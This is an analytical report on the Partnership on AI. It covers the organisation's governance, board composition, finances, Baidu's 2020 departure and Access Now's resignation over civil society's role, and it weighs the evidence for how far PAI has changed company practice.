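# Departures from the Partnership on AI: Access Now, Baidu and later membership changes

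## What is the Partnership on AI, and who governs and pays for it?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a US nonprofit in which technology companies, universities and civil society groups work out good practice for artificial intelligence. Its full name is the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Civil society groups are organisations that are neither companies nor governments, such as rights groups. PAI is a multistakeholder body, meaning that these different kinds of members write shared recommendations together. It is separate from the Global Partnership on AI, whose members are governments.

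In 2020 PAI lost Baidu, the search company that was its only Chinese corporate member, and Access Now, a human rights group that saw civil society's role in PAI shrinking. Knowing how PAI admits members, who sits on its board and where its money comes from makes both exits easier to judge.

### Founding and purpose

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft presented the new organisation on 28 September 2016 at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, counted five giants, evidently treating DeepMind as part of Google, which had bought it in 2014. The founders wanted to "advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices" on hard ethical questions (DeepMind, 2016). According to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, they pledged money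 for several years without disclosing how much, and meant the nonprofit to be "fiercely independent". eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) noted that it would publish its research under an open licence.

Apple joined four months later, in January 2017, when Tom Gruber, who worked on the company's Siri assistant, took a board seat along with six people from outside the founding companies, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists Apple among the six companies whose researchers led the creation of PAI in late 2016, counting Google and DeepMind as one. PAI's tax return gives 2017 as its year of formation, which lends some support to calling Apple a founder.

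### What PAI produces

The Partnership on AI (PAI) mostly writes guidance. On its 2026 home page, it presents a framework for safely releasing foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run), practices for synthetic media such as AI-made video, and guidelines for sharing AI's economic gains with workers. Its newer work covers AI agents and outside checks on AI systems. PAI also holds conferences and briefs policymakers, and partners can take part in all of this work.

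In *How We Work*, the Partnership on AI (PAI) sets two conditions that shape its agenda. A topic must need the expertise of researchers or technologists at technology companies, and a line of work must offer clear opportunities for action with PAI's partners. These conditions are sensible for a body that wants companies to change what they do, but they also make it harder for PAI to take up a subject on which the companies have nothing to contribute.

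PAI's guidance is not binding. PAI is a charity with no regulatory power, and its published governance rules contain no duty to follow its recommendations and no penalty for partners that ignore them. Its influence comes from organisations choosing to use its work. According to PAI's report on 2025, eighteen supporters of its synthetic media framework submitted case studies, which PAI then analysed. PAI also notes in the report that a publication from NIST, the US standards agency, cited its study of how model developers document their systems.

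### Joining and leaving

PAI calls its members partners. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, organisations may apply at any time of the year, and the board of directors must approve each application. For-profit partners then make a charitable contribution every year. PAI does not mention such a payment for nonprofit partners or give a scale of contributions for companies, although there is an outside estimate for Baidu.

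The Partnership on AI (PAI) sets out no rules for leaving. Its governance page doesn't cover notice, expulsion, or whether PAI must tell the public when a partner leaves. An older version of the page, from when Meta was still called Facebook, has the same rules on joining and also has none on leaving. Company contributions are annual, so a firm could presumably leave by not renewing, but PAI does not explain what happens to a partner that stops paying.

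PAI's public announcements have the same gap. The headlines in the Partnership on AI's *Workstream* (2026), which run from December 2024 to February 2026, include new partners, directors and committees, but no partner's departure. The same is true of the Partnership on AI's *Latest Posts* (2026) for the weeks up to 2 April 2026 and its *Latest Posts* (2026) for July to 8 October. PAI does announce when individual directors leave. To learn that a partner organisation has left, an outsider usually has to rely on the partner's own statement, a journalist's question or a comparison of old and new partner lists. A name missing from a list does not show who ended the relationship or why.

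### The board

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and from not-for-profit organisations. The board began with six of each. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had one director, and Google and DeepMind shared one. PAI recruited the other six from civil society, universities and philanthropy, including Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit.

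The Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, in a version from before August 2025, lists 18 directors. They split evenly between companies and non-companies if the BBC, a public broadcaster, counts as a non-company and OpenAI as a company. In 2017, OpenAI was counted as a non-company. The balance therefore depends on how PAI classifies organisations as well as on how many directors come from each side.

Google and DeepMind share a board seat that rotates between them from year to year. The Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, from about 2021, lists both Greg Corrado of Google and Thore Graepel of DeepMind, probably because the seat was changing hands. Graepel is on PAI's tax returns for 2019 and 2020, and Corrado is on the one for 2021. Board members from founding companies have tended to pass their seats to colleagues. According to PAI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members*, Graepel took over Mustafa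 Suleyman's DeepMind seat, and Prem Natarajan took over Ralf Herbrich's Amazon seat.

Directors approve PAI's overall research and strategic framework and decide on applications from would-be partners. They have no say over the substance or outcome of individual projects. PAI says this limit is meant to stop directors from dictating what projects find, including when the findings run against the founding companies' profits. The board still has real power, because approving the framework gives it influence over which projects exist.

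Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, has chaired the board since March 2026. The Partnership on AI named two vice-chairs with him: Natarajan, who has moved from Amazon to the bank Capital One, and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab. Aythora is the first chair from outside the founding companies. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft held the post from the beginning until October 2023, when Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded him (Partnership on AI, 2023). Holland is now chair emeritus.

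The most recent full roster dates from the end of 2025. Besides Aythora, Natarajan, Turner Lee and Holland, it contains these directors:

| Companies | Other organisations |
|---|---|
| Natasha Crampton, Microsoft | Esha Bhandari, ACLU |
| Helen King, Google DeepMind | Christina Colclough, The Why Not Lab |
| Lama Nachman, earlier listed under Intel Labs | Angela Kane, Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation |
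| Rohit Prasad, Amazon | Vukosi Marivate, University of Pretoria |
| Rob Sherman, Meta | Lori McGlinchey, Ford Foundation |
| Brittany Smith, OpenAI | Martin Tisné, Current AI |
| | Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Brown University |

IBM has no director listed, which is odd for a founder. In August 2025 the Partnership on AI (PAI) announced that Roslyn Docktor, an IBM vice-president, was joining the board along with King and Colclough, while IBM's Francesca Rossi, a founding director, was stepping down. Yet PAI's *Annual Report 2025* names only King and Colclough as new directors, and PAI does not explain the difference there. The same report still lists IBM as a partner, so a company can evidently be a member without having a director. Without Docktor, the board had eight directors on the company side and nine on the other.

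### The Expert Council

The SAIGE Council, listed as "Expert Council" in PAI's 2026 site menu, is a standing group of researchers that PAI launched in October 2025 with 13 members. They include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Rafael Zanatta of the rights group Data Privacy Brasil. According to the Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council*, the group meets regularly to advise on PAI's new strategic plan. Its mandate is to build an evidence-based consensus on the current state of AI, identify questions that need research, and recommend action. It is meant to produce a public roadmap, and its subjects range from AI agents and labour to the environment and democracy.

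At the launch, the Partnership on AI described the council as an internal adviser that would hold PAI's work to the highest standards of independence and rigour. The council's ties to PAI's management and to Microsoft weaken that description. PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, chairs the council. A gift from Microsoft set up the fund that supports it, and one of the council's 13 members works at Microsoft. The Partnership on AI (2024) did not disclose the size of the gift when announcing it. The council can bring in expertise that PAI's staff of about 28 lacks, but PAI has published nothing that gives it the power to block or overrule decisions.

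### The money

US nonprofits of PAI's size file an annual return, Form 990, that discloses their income, spending and directors. The news organisation ProPublica collects these returns, and the figures below come from its *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. All amounts are rounded and in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
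|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

PAI spent more than it took in every year from 2019 to 2023. The shortfalls totaled $7.3 million, a little over half of what it had at the end of 2018. It had built up that reserve in its first two years, when it took in $17.7 million and spent only $3.8 million. Accounting rules probably explain part of this pattern. American nonprofits generally record an unconditional pledge as revenue when the donor makes it, even if the cash arrives over several years, and the founding companies' grants were multi-year. The early deficits therefore don't necessarily mean that PAI was in trouble. By the end of 2023, though, its net assets equalled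 about ten months of that year's spending, down from about 21 months at the end of 2019, so it relied more on each year's new contributions.

The recovery in 2024 came from donors, whose contributions rose from $5.9 million to $8.4 million, according to the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Microsoft's gift for the expert council that December may account for part of the rise. The Partnership also received $0.5 million in rent.

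These totals do not separate company money from foundation money. For 2025, PAI reported that 53% of its revenue was corporate and 47% philanthropic. It gave no dollar total with these percentages, and they do not show how much any one company paid. The corporate share could come from many similar contributions or from a few very large ones, which would give a single donor far more leverage. PAI has named the MacArthur, Ford, Knight and Sloan foundations among its funders, and in 2026 it received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund. Like company donors, foundations have had seats on the board. Ford has a director there now, and MacArthur had one for years.

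PAI treats its main corporate funding as general operating support, meaning money for the organisation as a whole rather than a particular project. Legally, these payments are charitable contributions, and the company receives no goods or services in return. PAI does this because, in its view, money earmarked for a project could give a corporate funder undue influence over its agenda or a particular programme. The rule offers some protection, since a company that dislikes a report on, say, workplace surveillance has no grant for that report to cancel. The company can still decline to contribute the following year, which would reduce PAI's whole budget.

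PAI applies this rule only to "primary corporate funding", so companies can still give other money for a specific purpose, as Microsoft did with its gift for the expert council.

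## Why did Baidu leave in 2020?

Baidu left PAI in June 2020, about 20 months after joining, and gave a financial reason for leaving. Many commentators suspected the motive was political. The amount involved was trivial for a company of Baidu's size, which is a reason to doubt its explanation, but there is little evidence of a political motive beyond the timing.

### Joining in October 2018

The Partnership on AI (2018) announced Baidu as its first member from China on 16 October 2018. Baidu runs China's largest search engine, and by then it also had the Apollo self-driving platform, a voice assistant and a cloud business. Dai, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, called the company "a national champion in artificial intelligence", a status that gave its membership some political weight from the start.

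Baidu was the first Chinese company and the first partner from mainland China to join the Partnership on AI. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had joined earlier, according to WARC, a marketing information service.

Both sides expected to learn something. Ya-Qin Zhang, Baidu's president, looked forward to "sharing our own insights and learning from our international peers". Baidu's AI leaders were to join PAI's working groups, three of which were already running, on labour and the economy, on safety-critical AI, and on fairness, transparency and accountability. Baidu had published a safety report on Apollo that July, so it had recent experience to offer the safety group. Synced's *China Gets a Piece of PAI* (2018) argued that Chinese companies were using AI in many industries, from healthcare to transport, and might run into practical problems that American companies had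 not yet met.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) described Baidu's admission as the start of its entry into China and planned to add more members there. Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, argued that a conversation about AI's future without China was "an incomplete conversation".

Relations between the US and China were already poor when Baidu joined in 2018. CNN (2018) reported the news in the context of the two countries' trade war, in which the Trump administration was accusing Beijing of stealing American companies' technology. China had also banned some of Baidu's fellow members. AI Business' *Baidu Becomes First Chinese Member Of Global AI Ethics Group* (2018), however, saw signs that relations were improving. Lyons acknowledged "substantial cultural and policy differences" between China and the West, but thought PAI was well placed to take a lead on them.

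Although PAI brought members together in Beijing during 2019, the plan to recruit in China had produced little by the start of 2020. The Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020), which opens with a letter dated 30 January 2020, lists 23 for-profit partners, and Baidu is the only Chinese company among them. The reason may not have been political, because PAI was then considering new partners from anywhere only "on a limited basis".

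### What Baidu and PAI said

WIRED first reported Baidu's exit in June 2020. Baidu cited PAI's high membership fees and its own financial troubles, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a summary of WIRED's story by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, quoted a statement in which Baidu said it shared PAI's vision and remained open to other ways of working with the industry on AI. "We are in discussions about renewing our membership," the company added. Lyons reported that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and "hopes to be able to resume membership in 2021".

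Baidu and Lyons both described a membership that had lapsed and might resume. Neither mentioned a quarrel over PAI's work, its governance or its other members. The quoted part of Baidu's statement does not mention money, and IndiaAI attributes the point about a weaker outlook to Lyons. She was in a position to know what Baidu had told PAI, but she also had good reason to be tactful about a partner she hoped to win back.

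### The cost explanation

WIRED estimated that each company contributed a few hundred thousand dollars a year, according to DeepLearning.AI. PAI's own figures give a similar amount. In January 2020 it projected revenue of $8.14 million for 2019, which comes to about $354,000 for each of its 23 for-profit partners. Actual revenue was lower, at about $267,000 per for-profit partner based on ProPublica's figures.

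Such a split overstates the average company's payment because foundations also gave money. But it may understate what a large company paid, since PAI's for-profit partners ranged from start-ups to Google and Microsoft.

The Partnership on AI's 2020 tax return is a better guide. It lists 14 large gifts with the donors' names removed. Seven were for exactly $400,000, and the others ranged from $300,000 to $1.1 million. The $400,000 figure looks like a standard rate for big companies, although some of the donors may be foundations. The 14 gifts total $7.05 million, and ProPublica puts all contributions that year at $7.3 million, so everyone else gave only about $250,000. Baidu could have been among the large donors or the small ones, but its size makes a payment near $400,000 plausible.

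On any of these figures the cost was tiny beside Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion:

| Basis for the estimate | Annual payment | Share of Baidu's 2019 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 2019 revenue of PAI, split 23 ways | $267,000 | 0.0017% |
| Projected 2019 revenue of PAI, split 23 ways | $354,000 | 0.0023% |
| Most common large gift in 2020 | $400,000 | 0.0026% |
| Largest gift in 2020 | $1,100,000 | 0.0071% |

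At $15.4 billion a year, Baidu took in $400,000 roughly every 14 minutes. It could afford to stay.

The explanation could still be true. Companies rarely judge a membership fee against their total revenue. A department pays it from its own budget, and a manager told to cut spending has to drop something. Many firms held back optional spending early in the pandemic, and an annual gift that bought nothing in return was easy to cut. Baidu's talk of renewing within months also fits a temporary saving better than a break with PAI. On this reading, "too expensive" meant that PAI was not worth the money that year, which even a very rich company can sincerely believe.

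The financial explanation lacks detail. Baidu's quoted statement does not include the amount of the fee or mention any wider cuts. The explanation would be much stronger if Baidu had dropped other memberships at the same time.

### The political explanation

IndiaAI and DeepLearning.AI reported that experts linked the exit to rising tension between the United States and China. In October 2019 the US government had put six Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, citing their involvement in human rights abuses. The list bars American firms from supplying listed companies with certain technology without a licence. Baidu was not one of the six. In the spring of 2020 the US tightened restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei, cutting its access to advanced chips. The two governments were also in dispute over the pandemic, Hong Kong and the detention of Uyghurs.

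The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments, began work in the same month that PAI lost Baidu, its only Chinese company. According to IndiaAI, the United States had joined the group to counter China's "twisting technology". American officials seeking international cooperation on AI now had a forum that left China out.

This climate could have pushed Baidu out in at least two ways. Baidu might have feared criticism at home for helping an American-led group write rules for AI. Or PAI's American members might have found a Chinese partner awkward once Washington had begun to punish Chinese AI companies over human rights. Either is plausible, but neither IndiaAI nor DeepLearning.AI offers evidence for it, such as an order from Beijing, pressure from a US member, or an account from inside Baidu. The known events establish that relations were getting worse when Baidu left, but not why it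 left.

Some of the chronology also does not fit a simple political explanation. The trade war had already begun when Baidu joined, so tension alone had not kept it away. PAI still listed Baidu as a partner in January 2020, more than three months after the US restrictions on the other six companies. On 30 June 2020, days after the news of the exit, the Open Invention Network (2020) announced Baidu as a new member. The network is a US-based group whose members agree not to use certain patents against one another, so Baidu was evidently not withdrawing from every American-led body. The comparison has limits, though, because a patent agreement directly protects a company's business and attracts much less political attention than a forum on AI ethics.

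The two explanations could both be true. Baidu had joined PAI to take part in a global discussion, but by 2020 the US and Chinese governments were increasingly treating AI as a contest. Worsening relations probably made membership less useful to Baidu, even if no one ordered it to leave. If Baidu was looking for savings, it could then have dropped PAI as one of the memberships that brought it least. This fits the known facts better than either explanation alone, but it remains an inference.

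### After the exit

Lyons, who had welcomed Baidu and spoken of its return, left PAI on 31 January 2021, early in the year Baidu hoped to rejoin. Lyons and Horvitz had announced the departure in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*. Rebecca Finlay took over, at first as acting director.

Baidu does not appear among the 119 partners in the Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), nor in the partner list in *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). It could have rejoined briefly between the two lists, but it had not resumed a lasting membership. Its absence is some evidence against the idea that Baidu left only to save money temporarily. It doesn't show whether Baidu lost interest, renewal talks failed, or the political climate later prevented its return.

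PAI's finances show no obvious damage. Its revenue rose in 2020, and losing a payment of $400,000, about 5% of that year's total, would have been noticeable but manageable.

### Is there still a Chinese presence in PAI?

PAI still had a Chinese member after Baidu left. The Hong Kong university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research was on the partner list at the start of 2020 and is also on the 2023 and 2025 lists. IndiaAI and DeepLearning.AI both described Baidu as PAI's only Chinese member, which was true only among companies.

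The Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, which the Carnegie Endowment set up with Tsinghua University in Beijing, is also on both later lists but not on the one from January 2020. It therefore seems to have joined after that date, possibly after Baidu left.

In 2025 PAI added Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, and listed China among the countries where that year's new partners are headquartered. Concordia researches AI safety and governance, advises leading AI companies and policymakers, and promotes international dialogue. Its founder, Brian Tse, expected membership to amplify its work through PAI's global community. PAI was evidently still willing to admit an organisation from mainland China, and at least one still saw a reason to join.

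None of these partners fills the role that observers had in mind for Baidu in 2018. PAI classifies two as academic centres, and the third is an adviser. They can explain Chinese research and policy to other members, and Concordia may be able to carry ideas back to Chinese developers. But they do not run a search engine or a fleet of self-driving cars, so they cannot change how such products work or report first-hand on what went wrong with them. Because PAI's guidance is voluntary, the lack of a large Chinese developer limits its reach.

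A Chinese-owned company can also commit to a piece of PAI's guidance without joining PAI. By the end of 2023 TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, was one of 18 organisations supporting PAI's framework for synthetic media, though it was not on the list of partners. For a firm in Baidu's position, this arrangement may be easier to justify than membership, both financially and to its government.

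## Why did Access Now resign, and does the evidence bear out its complaint?

Access Now resigned from PAI on 13 October 2020, four months after the news of Baidu's exit. Baidu had given financial reasons for leaving, but Access Now objected to PAI itself. Access Now was right that PAI could show little change in corporate behaviour in 2020, and most of the evidence of change since then comes from PAI and the companies involved. It is much harder to establish whether civil society was losing influence inside PAI, because neither side has published the details that would settle it.

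### What Access Now hoped for

Access Now, which works on human rights in digital technology, joined PAI in 2019 hoping to help write evidence-based policies and to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It planned to research how AI affects those rights and to develop recommendations that companies could use in their everyday work.

Access Now was already wary of relying on voluntary ethics. Its staff member Fanny Hidvegi belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, and the organisation regarded such principles as a first step that needed to be backed by binding safeguards. It also wanted "a balanced mix of business and civil society representatives" in policy work. PAI could offer a mix, but it had no power to make anything binding, so Access Now was likely to be disappointed on that point from the start.

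### Two reasons for leaving

Access Now resigned partly because it lacked influence. In its resignation letter, it described "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in PAI. It had not seen PAI change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. However, the letter contains no examples, such as a company that had ignored advice or a project that had shut out rights groups. Access Now had also been a member for only about a year, so it had seen little of PAI's earlier work first-hand.

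Access Now's other reason for resigning was that its aims differed from the partnership's. It wanted human rights impact assessments and "red lines", or outright bans on certain uses of AI. It rejected approaches based on ethics, risk management or "sandboxing", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Above all, it wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance.

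PAI's members were divided on that question. VentureBeat (2020) pointed out that the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members, had led or supported bans on facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft, also members, were among the technology's best-known vendors. A body that seeks consensus between these groups cannot endorse a ban unless the vendors agree to give up a product.

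More seats for rights groups would not have changed this, because even in a balanced PAI the vendors could have withheld their agreement, leaving a text weaker than a ban or no text at all. Access Now recognised that PAI's work could not be "brought in line with" its position. Its argument about aims therefore holds even if PAI treated civil society fairly. The argument is a good reason for a group that wants bans to leave, but it does not show that PAI was badly run.

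PAI did work on facial recognition that year. Its *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems*, published in February 2020, drew on workshops that began in September 2019. PAI wanted the paper to explain how the systems work and give policymakers and others a common language for discussing them. The paper could help a legislator draft a law, but it took no position on whether anyone should use the technology, which was the question that mattered most to Access Now.

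Meanwhile, opponents of facial recognition were making progress outside PAI. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, all passed bans in 2019. In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling the technology to American police. Public pressure is a more obvious cause of those decisions than anything PAI had published. Given these events, it was reasonable for Access Now to want to concentrate on governments that were open to bans.

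### PAI's reply

Lyons, PAI's executive director, responded to the complaint about influence by telling VentureBeat that changing industry practice in meaningful ways is slow, and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She expected its work with technology companies to produce results over the following year and saw early signs of this in "some of the incremental choices" its corporate members had made.

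Her main example was the deepfake detection challenge, a competition to build algorithms that recognise AI-manipulated video. Facebook ran the contest, PAI oversaw its governance, and Microsoft also took part. The contest is weak evidence of changed behaviour, because a company can join a research contest without changing how it treats its users or consults rights groups, and Facebook was taking part in its own project.

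Lyons also said PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had changed how companies handled those problems internally, but she declined to name the companies, so outsiders could not check her claim. Her request for patience was fair for a young organisation, but in making it she conceded much of what Access Now had said about results. In the remarks VentureBeat quoted, she did not respond to the charge that civil society's role was shrinking.

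On facial recognition, Lyons said that PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact and is not always "in the best position to take a stance". When it is not, it tries to inform the debate. The policy is coherent, but it raises the question of which cases PAI chooses.

The Partnership on AI announced on 16 December 2020, nine weeks after the resignation, that Lyons would leave. It said she was leaving to pursue a new opportunity and make time for personal commitments. Neither she nor Horvitz mentioned Access Now, and no known source links the two departures.

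### Why PAI opposed one technology and not the other

PAI had already opposed a use of AI. Courts use algorithmic risk assessment tools to help decide whether to jail people awaiting trial. In April 2019, PAI warned that these tools were not ready to replace cash bail and called for a suspension of their use, according to VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI's Terah Lyons talks ethics washing, moonshots, and power*.

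Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, offered an explanation for this choice in his 2019 Intercept article *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*. None of the major companies in PAI sold risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions, so they lost no business by opposing them. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft all operated in the much larger facial recognition market.

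Ochigame had seen some of PAI's work from the inside because the Media Lab was a member. In November 2018, PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk assessment. Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft. Their research had led them to oppose risk assessment tools altogether, while PAI was setting out minimum requirements for using them responsibly. One colleague thought the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another wrote that no nonprofit had "any power in PAI" and that their membership mainly made PAI look legitimate.

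The lab's director, Joichi Ito, made a similar complaint to a hedge fund executive: "They water down stuff we try to say." Ochigame and his colleagues urged Ito to take the lab out of PAI. Ochigame wanted academic and nonprofit members to quit, explain why in public and form their own alliance. Access Now quit and publicly explained why less than two years later, but the Media Lab was still on PAI's partner list for 2025.

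Ochigame's account, which he supports with messages written at the time, shows that others shared Access Now's frustration. It also gives some evidence against his colleague's claim that nonprofits had no power. After the criticism, PAI added that many experts thought it unjust to detain anyone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession", but the call for a suspension that VentureBeat reported was much firmer than the passage he quotes. He also opposed the tools and had volunteered with one of the groups campaigning against them, which he disclosed.

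His explanation for PAI's silence on facial recognition is plausible, but comparing two technologies cannot prove it. Facial recognition also has many more uses than pretrial risk scores, from unlocking a phone to searching a crowd, so agreeing on a single position would have been harder even without vendors taking part.

PAI's record on market power gives Ochigame some support. Lyons told VentureBeat in October 2020 that PAI had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies, and had no steering committee on the subject. A week earlier, a US House committee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies. All four were founding companies of PAI. PAI did have an initiative on sharing AI's economic gains more widely, which addresses some effects of that power but does not directly address the companies' dominance.

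In her 2019 interview, Lyons acknowledged the risk of PAI being seen as a "fig leaf for industry", but said companies could not veto work on the grounds that it might make them look bad. That may well be true of finished projects. But PAI looks for topics on which it can act together with its partners, and if staff avoid subjects on which agreement looks impossible, the effect on its agenda could be much the same as if companies had a veto.

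### How many partners are civil society groups?

If civil society's role means its share of the membership, it did not shrink. In Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017), 17 of the 32 partners are nonprofits, or 53%. By the time Access Now left, PAI had more than 100 members, and over half were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups. In its report on 2023, the Partnership on AI divided its partners into three groups:

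| PAI's category | Partners in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 74 | 62% |
| Academic | 26 | 22% |
| Industry | 19 | 16% |

The civil society figure surprisingly includes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Software.org, the foundation of the software industry's trade group BSA. Counting both as industry would still leave civil society with 72 partners, a 61% majority.

The breadth of the category matters more. It also includes three United Nations agencies, professional societies such as the Association for Computing Machinery, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which have funded PAI. By a rough count from the names, between 12 and 20 of the 74 are groups that mainly campaign for people's rights, as Access Now does, depending on how strictly one defines them. Their role in PAI could be shrinking even while its civil society total rises.

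Membership numbers are also a poor measure of influence, because the board approves PAI's strategy and partners do not vote on it. A better measure would be who attended the working groups, whose comments changed the drafts and which objections PAI rejected, but PAI publishes little of this information. VentureBeat noted that PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Without such records, outsiders cannot confirm or refute Access Now's claim of a shrinking role.

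PAI has tried to make it easier for smaller groups to take part. Lyons argued in 2019 that nonprofits could not be expected to participate without compensation and other support, because they had so few resources compared with technology companies. Nonprofit partners pay no dues, according to *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025). These measures make it easier for nonprofits to participate, but they cannot make companies follow the advice they receive at PAI.

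### How did PAI classify OpenAI's board seat?

PAI's report on 2023 lists 14 directors. Seven worked for Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. The other seven came from the BBC, the MacArthur Foundation, the University of Washington, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, AI Collaborative, the Brookings Institution and OpenAI. The board therefore met PAI's rule of equal numbers of for-profit and nonprofit directors only if OpenAI's director, Brittany Smith, counted as nonprofit.

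PAI probably counted her under civil society, since it lists OpenAI there in the same report. A nonprofit still controlled OpenAI at the time, so the label had some legal basis. But OpenAI was selling AI products in competition with Google and other companies on the board. If OpenAI counts as a company, the board had eight company directors and six others.

Smith's career does not settle the matter. She had worked at DeepMind, but also at the nonprofit research institute Data & Society and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, according to CSaP's *Brittany Smith*. PAI may have considered her background as well as her employer.

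The later board of 18, by contrast, is evenly split only if OpenAI is counted on the company side. PAI seems to have moved OpenAI's seat to that side, but it has not published an explanation. Its partner lists don't clarify this, because the 2025 list is alphabetical and has no sector headings.

The 2023 count shows that PAI could meet its parity rule while a leading AI developer held one of the nonprofit seats. Even under a strict count, rights groups would not have held half the board, because the nonprofit side also included a broadcaster, a university and a foundation. The count dates from three years after Access Now resigned, so it cannot show how the board treated civil society in 2020.

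### Have companies changed what they do?

The clearest documented change is at DeepMind. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at DeepMind* (Jindal, November 2022) describes how the company adopted PAI's recommendations on data workers, the people who label data and check the output of AI systems. PAI and DeepMind wrote two pages of guidelines, changed the company's ethics review, and produced a checklist for giving workers clear instructions, a table for comparing suppliers and a spreadsheet of living wages in places where data workers commonly live. They tested these with small teams before introducing them across the organisation.

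In this case, a named company changed a specific practice because of PAI, which is what Access Now had found missing. The change came two years after the resignation, which gives some support to Lyons's plea for time. But Jindal worked for PAI, and the team that carried out the changes came from PAI and DeepMind. The study's summary gives only the reactions of DeepMind's researchers, who found the new process efficient. Those reactions do not show whether data workers were paid or treated better.

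PAI's largest body of evidence comes from its synthetic media framework, launched in February 2023. Meta and Microsoft joined that June (Axios, *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on “synthetic media”*, 2023). PAI could not force supporters to follow the framework, but it required them to submit case studies of how they were applying it.

Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) analysed the first 11 cases in *From Principles to Practices*. TikTok had given users a switch for labelling AI-made content, and OpenAI was building information about an image's origin into its image generator. Synthesia, which makes AI video, was blocking some harmful videos before users could create them. The Canadian broadcaster CBC had decided against using AI to hide a news source's identity. A second round in November 2024 included Meta and Microsoft (Partnership on AI, 2024).

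These are real practices, but it is difficult to tell how much PAI influenced them. The organisations wrote their own case studies and had considerable freedom over what to include. They were also under pressure from elsewhere. In July 2023, for example, the White House published voluntary commitments by large AI companies to mark AI-made content. A company could therefore match PAI's framework without having changed anything because of it.

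Leibowicz and Cardona, who both worked at PAI, discussed the criticism that companies use voluntary rules to hold off regulation, and wrote that "this is often true." They hoped that civil society groups outside PAI would eventually be able to press the companies for more detail. That would come closer to the systematic consultation Access Now had wanted, but in 2024 it was still a plan.

The case studies do contain some evidence that civil society influenced PAI's guidance. WITNESS, a human rights group, proposed that the framework put more weight on consent when AI depicts real people. It also suggested approaching relatives or estates when the person was dead or missing. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) includes both ideas in its recommendations. A rights group could evidently affect what PAI recommended, at least on a subject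 where no one was asking companies to give up a product.

### What other members think

Some civil society organisations have judged PAI more favourably than Access Now did. When Data & Society (2017) joined, it argued for countering both utopian and dystopian ideas about AI through engagement backed by grounded research. Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation, who joined the board in 2024, called PAI "a rare and important forum" for industry and civil society. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who became a director at the same time, hoped to find common ground, even though the ACLU had campaigned for bans on facial recognition. Both comments come from PAI's own announcement, where one would expect praise, but the ACLU's decision to take a seat suggests that a rights group can seek bans elsewhere and still find PAI useful.

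Leibowicz's 2025 study offers more candid opinions. She interviewed 23 people about synthetic media, 13 of them from organisations that took part in the deepfake challenge or the later framework. Only three of the 13 represented civil society. Leibowicz disclosed that she had led both projects for PAI and knew several interviewees professionally. The sample also leaves out groups that stayed away from the projects, so it probably favours PAI.

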